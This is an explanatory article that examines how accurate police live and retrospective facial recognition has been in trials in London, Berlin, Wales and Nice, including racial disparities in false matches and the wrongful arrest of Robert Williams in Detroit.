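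The Met commissioned two University of Essex researchers to evaluate its trials, and they attended six in Soho, Romford and Stratford. Fussey and Murray's *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019) became the best-known criticism of the technology in Britain. According to Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, 8 of the system's 42 matches were correct, making it 81% inaccurate.

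The 81% figure counts every unconfirmed match as wrong. Yeung and Li point out that officers in crowded streets could not find and stop everyone who had triggered an alert, so some of those 34 matches may have been right. The Met attacked the findings, but its own figures are consistent with a large majority of alerts being wrong. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, cites an evaluation of four early deployments in which the software recognised about 72% of enrolled people and wrongly flagged about one in 1,000 other passers-by. At those rates, false alerts outnumber correct ones whenever fewer than about one in 720 passers-by is on the watchlist.

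Yeung and Li argue that trials aimed at real suspects cannot count misses. If a wanted person walks past and the software does not react, nobody learns that they were there. The 72% therefore can't be the share of wanted people in the crowd whom the software recognized. To measure that share, testers need people whose passes in front of the camera they can count.

The watchlist also grew during the London trials, from about 250 people to more than 2,000. Yeung and Li report that the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, identified the larger watchlist in an evaluation as a key reason for the rise in arrests. A longer list makes it more likely that someone in the crowd is on it, so arrests can increase even if the software doesn't improve.

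### 405 volunteers in the crowd

NPL measured misses directly in July and August 2022, in a test that Mansfield describes. The researchers recruited 405 volunteers aged 12 to 76, mostly acting extras and police cadets, and photographed them in the style of custody portraits. The volunteers then walked repeatedly through the crowds at five police deployments, four in central London and one in Cardiff. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge after every walk to record who had passed and when.

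NPL ran the recorded video through the police's software, NEC's NeoFace V4, with a test watchlist of about 178,000 custody photos. The watchlists the police used that day did not include the volunteers. NPL ran the video once with the volunteers' portraits on the test list, to count misses, and once without them, to count false matches. Each count covered about 4,000 walks.

| Threshold | Volunteers recognised | Wrongly flagged, 178,000 photos | Expected with 10,000 photos | Expected with 1,000 photos |
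|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | below 0.004% | below 0.001% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | below 0.004% | below 0.001% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% | 0.002% |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 89% | 0.30% | 0.017% | 0.002% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% | 0.003% |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% | 0.007% |

The last two columns are estimates. The researchers assumed that the false positive rate is proportional to the size of the watchlist, so for a watchlist of 10,000 photos they divided the measured rate by 17.8. The often-quoted rate of one in 6,000 comes from 12 false matches, which involved only seven volunteers. A different group of 405 people could easily have produced half or twice as many false matches.

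The best-known recognition rate, 89%, also came from a second attempt. The first run, at the default threshold of 0.60, recognised 85%. The researchers then set the software to accept less clear and less frontal faces in the London videos and retested it on the same footage. They had already made a similar change for Cardiff, where extreme heat had disabled the original cameras. The replacement camera recorded smaller faces at a steeper angle, and recognition fell well below the earlier level until they adjusted the software.

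The software recognised fewer volunteers in crowds, where other people hid their faces. It recognised 91% of volunteers when 70 or fewer people a minute walked towards the camera, and 85% when there were more. On the most crowded day, it recognised 91% of volunteers taller than 170 centimetres but only 77% of shorter ones, probably because taller people blocked the camera's view. Many of the youngest volunteers attended that day, which partly explains why recognition was lower for people under 21 (84%) than for those over 42 (93%).

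Other conditions made the test easier than a search for a fugitive. The portraits were sharp and at most a day or two old, whereas a custody photo may be ten years old. The researchers also told the volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. Some volunteers wore sunhats and sunglasses, but the test didn't measure how much these reduced recognition. It also didn't measure the benefit of adding several photos of a wanted person to the watchlist, which British guidance suggests where possible.

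At the lowest threshold, 0.56, Black volunteers made up 22 of the 33 people wrongly matched, although they accounted for 29% of the walks. At 0.60 and above, false matches were too few to show a significant difference between groups. Mansfield recommends a threshold of at least 0.60 where possible.

The National Physical Laboratory (2026) later reused the same footage to test a rival product, Corsight's Apollo 4. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, Apollo 4 also recognised 89% of volunteers, and wrongly flagged one passer-by in 5,700 with 18,000 photos on the watchlist. Its false positive rate was almost the same as NeoFace's, although its watchlist was nearly twice as long. Reusing the footage makes the products easier to compare, but all of it was filmed on five sunny days in 2022.

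Essex Police, which uses the Corsight software, paused its deployments. *LFR understanding the results* (2026), published by the force, says that both the NPL test and a Cambridge study found the software better at recognising Black men than any other group. The difference was statistically significant in the Cambridge study but not in the NPL test. It means that a Black man on the watchlist is more likely to be stopped than a white man on the same list.

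### Berlin: worse photos but more matches

Of all police trials, the one at Berlin's Südkreuz station came closest to testing how reference photos affect live recognition. It ran from August 2017 to July 2018 and tested three competing systems. Volunteers carried transmitters so the police could check whether the software had missed them. Yeung and Li report 312 volunteers in the first phase and 201 in the second.

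The interior minister, Thomas de Maizière, wanted to know whether the systems would work with the poor photos police often have, according to DW's *Facial recognition surveillance test extended*. The German government describes the design in its answer to questions from members of parliament, published as the Deutscher Bundestag's *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018). For the first six months, the gallery held high-quality photos of the volunteers. For the next six, it held several stills of each volunteer from the station's own cameras. (Yeung and Li describe the second phase as a test of software that detects suspicious behaviour, but the government says that was a separate project planned for 2019.)

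The results were better in the second phase, which used worse photos. When an alert from any of the three systems counted as a recognition, the share of volunteers recognised rose from 76.7% in the first phase to more than 80% in the second. The false positive rate fell from 0.67% to 0.34%.

The quality and number of photos changed together, so this does not show that poor photos are better. The new photos also came from the cameras the systems were watching, so they probably had similar angles and lighting to the probes. The members of parliament raised this objection, and the government replied that it saw no effect because other stations had similar cameras. But a similar camera at another station would still have different light and a different view of the passengers. To separate the causes, the police would have had to compare results from one good photo with results from several good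 ones, and then test stills from another station.

Requiring the three systems to agree reduced false alerts far more than the change of photos did. In the second phase, the false positive rate fell from 0.34% when an alert from any system was accepted to 0.00018% when all three had to agree, while recognition fell to about two thirds. About 26,000 people a day passed the test cameras, so requiring agreement would reduce false alerts from about 88 a day to one about every three weeks. The lower rate is uncertain because it corresponds to only about four false alerts among the two million people checked. But the trade-off resembles the one Pangelinan and colleagues found when they required ten networks to agree.

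The trial ran through a winter, so it could also have provided data on partly covered faces, but the police did not record how often volunteers wore scarves and hats or how this affected recognition. The government says only that spot checks found no fundamental problem with such clothing.

### Poor watchlists in Wales and eight volunteers in Nice

South Wales Police ran 69 trials between 2017 and 2020, many of them at football matches, concerts and other large events. As in London, police were looking for real suspects and could not count how many the system missed. The watchlists mixed custody portraits with low-quality pictures from social media, which reportedly reduced overall performance a great deal. Researchers at Cardiff University ran a separate controlled trial on image quality, and the police adjusted their watchlists as a result. Mansfield adds that poor watchlist photos had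 caused more false alerts in earlier deployments, so they can harm strangers as well as make suspects harder to find.

The Cardiff researchers could not establish exactly how a watchlist's size and make-up affected results, partly because both kept changing. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that the Welsh trials had broken data protection, equality and human rights law, but it did not rule out police use of the technology in general.

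The trial in Nice lasted three days during the 2019 carnival. Six cameras watched one entrance, where people queued for bag checks. Eight volunteers supplied photos to test identity checks, including one who wore a disguise and one whose photo was 40 years old. The city called the trial a success, but even eight correct results out of eight would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 31% (at 95% confidence).

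### What London's police report now

The Met has used live face recognition regularly since 2020. Its statement *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. Over a quarter were for offences involving violence against women and girls. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the Met scanned more than three million faces in the same period and recorded ten false alerts, a rate of 0.0003%.

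There were 962 arrests and ten false alerts, so if each arrest followed a correct alert, about 99% of alerts were correct. The true share is probably higher, because a correct alert does not always lead to an arrest. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group that opposes the technology, says most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. The software may still have recognised them correctly, because police watchlists also include people under court restrictions, such as some sex offenders.

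This result is very different from 8 confirmed matches out of 42, mainly because the reported false positive rate fell from about one in 1,000 to about one in 300,000. The new rate is even far lower than the one in 6,000 that NPL's test predicted for the default threshold, which would have meant about 500 false alerts among three million faces.

A stricter threshold could explain most of that difference. At a threshold of 0.64, NPL found no false matches, but the software recognised only 79% of the volunteers. If the Met's cameras perform as they did in the test at that setting, about one in five wanted people with a visible face walks past without an alert. The police also count scanned faces rather than people, so if the cameras scan one person several times, the rate of false alerts per person is higher than 0.0003%.

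Eight of the ten false alerts involved people from Black ethnic backgrounds. The Met says this is a very small sample and that the imbalance is not statistically significant. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the imbalance unless nearly half of the people scanned were Black. If a quarter were, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance only about once in every 2,400 sets of ten. The make-up of the watchlist could explain part of the imbalance, because false matches usually involve two people of similar background.

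Figures for all of 2025 are similar. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports 1,010 arrests from more than 3.5 million faces, or about three per 10,000. Arrests were less frequent in Westminster, where cameras cover busy tourist areas. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports 147 arrests there from more than a million faces in 34 deployments.

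Supporters argue that these arrests justify the scanning. In *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, Met commissioner Mark Rowley calls the technology one of policing's biggest breakthroughs and cites more than 2,100 arrests in total and 12 false alerts in the previous year. Many of those arrested were wanted for serious crimes, and over 1,000 of the people arrested by autumn 2025 had already been charged or cautioned. Big Brother Watch objects to scanning millions of people who are not suspected of anything, and this objection would apply even if the software made no mistakes.

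The arrest figures show that the cameras find wanted people, but not how many of them the police would have caught anyway. Yeung and Li argue that nobody has systematically tested the benefit to policing. Ordinary deployments also can't reveal the recognition rate, however many there are. Suppose one force recognises 90% of 1,000 enrolled passers-by and another recognises 45% of 2,000. Both report 900 correct alerts, but the first missed 100 people and the second missed 1,100.

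### Searches of recorded images

Police also search their databases with pictures taken earlier, such as a still from a shop's security camera. In these *retrospective* searches, investigators have to use whatever picture they have, whereas in live recognition police control the cameras and the watchlist. The gallery is also often much larger than a live watchlist.

In NPL's 2022 test of this kind of search, the software ranked the right person first for every one of about 4,000 photos of the volunteers, including selfies and casual outdoor pictures, from a gallery of more than 178,000 photos. But these were mostly good pictures, since the photographer generally retook any that were out of focus or blurred by movement, or that showed closed eyes. Mansfield warns that the software may not do as well with poorer images.

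Even with these photos, no threshold could have separated all the correct matches from all the incorrect ones. The highest score between two different people, apart from a pair of identical twins, was 0.653. Thirteen correct matches scored lower, typically because of reflections or shadows over the eyes. They still counted as successes because every volunteer was enrolled and the search used no threshold.

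The National Physical Laboratory (2025) later used the same collection to test the Cognitec software that searches Britain's Police National Database. The technology news site DIGIT reports false positive rates of 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. Among people who were not enrolled, a search for a Black person was therefore almost 140 times as likely to return a false match as a search for a white person. Rank-1 results, such as those from the 2022 test of NEC's software, don't measure this gap because they cover only searches for enrolled people.

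The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee police forces, called the bias concerning and said the absence of known harm in individual cases was "more by luck than design". The deputy information commissioner, Emily Keaney, was disappointed that the regulator had not heard about the problem earlier. In *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, the Home Office says it has asked the police inspectorate to investigate, while police chiefs are confident that existing training and checks protect the public.

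### How a weak match becomes an arrest

The wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit shows how such checks can fail. In October 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole watches from a shop. Michigan State Police used a poor-quality still from the shop's security video to search a database of about 49 million photos. An examiner selected an old driving licence photo of Williams from the software's ranked list of candidates as a possible match.

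A gallery that large almost certainly contains lookalikes, and the examiner had little to tell them apart by because the face in the still was blurred and partly shaded. The list would have contained names even if the thief was not in the database.

The state police reported that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. Detroit police then showed six photos, including the one of Williams, to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft. The contractor picked Williams, but this was not independent evidence because it relied on the same video and resemblance. The detectives did not establish where Williams was during the theft.

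Officers arrested Williams at home in January 2020, in front of his family, and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case. Detroit police also wrongly arrested Michael Oliver in 2019 and Porcha Woodruff in 2023 after face recognition searches. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone based only on a face recognition result, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one.
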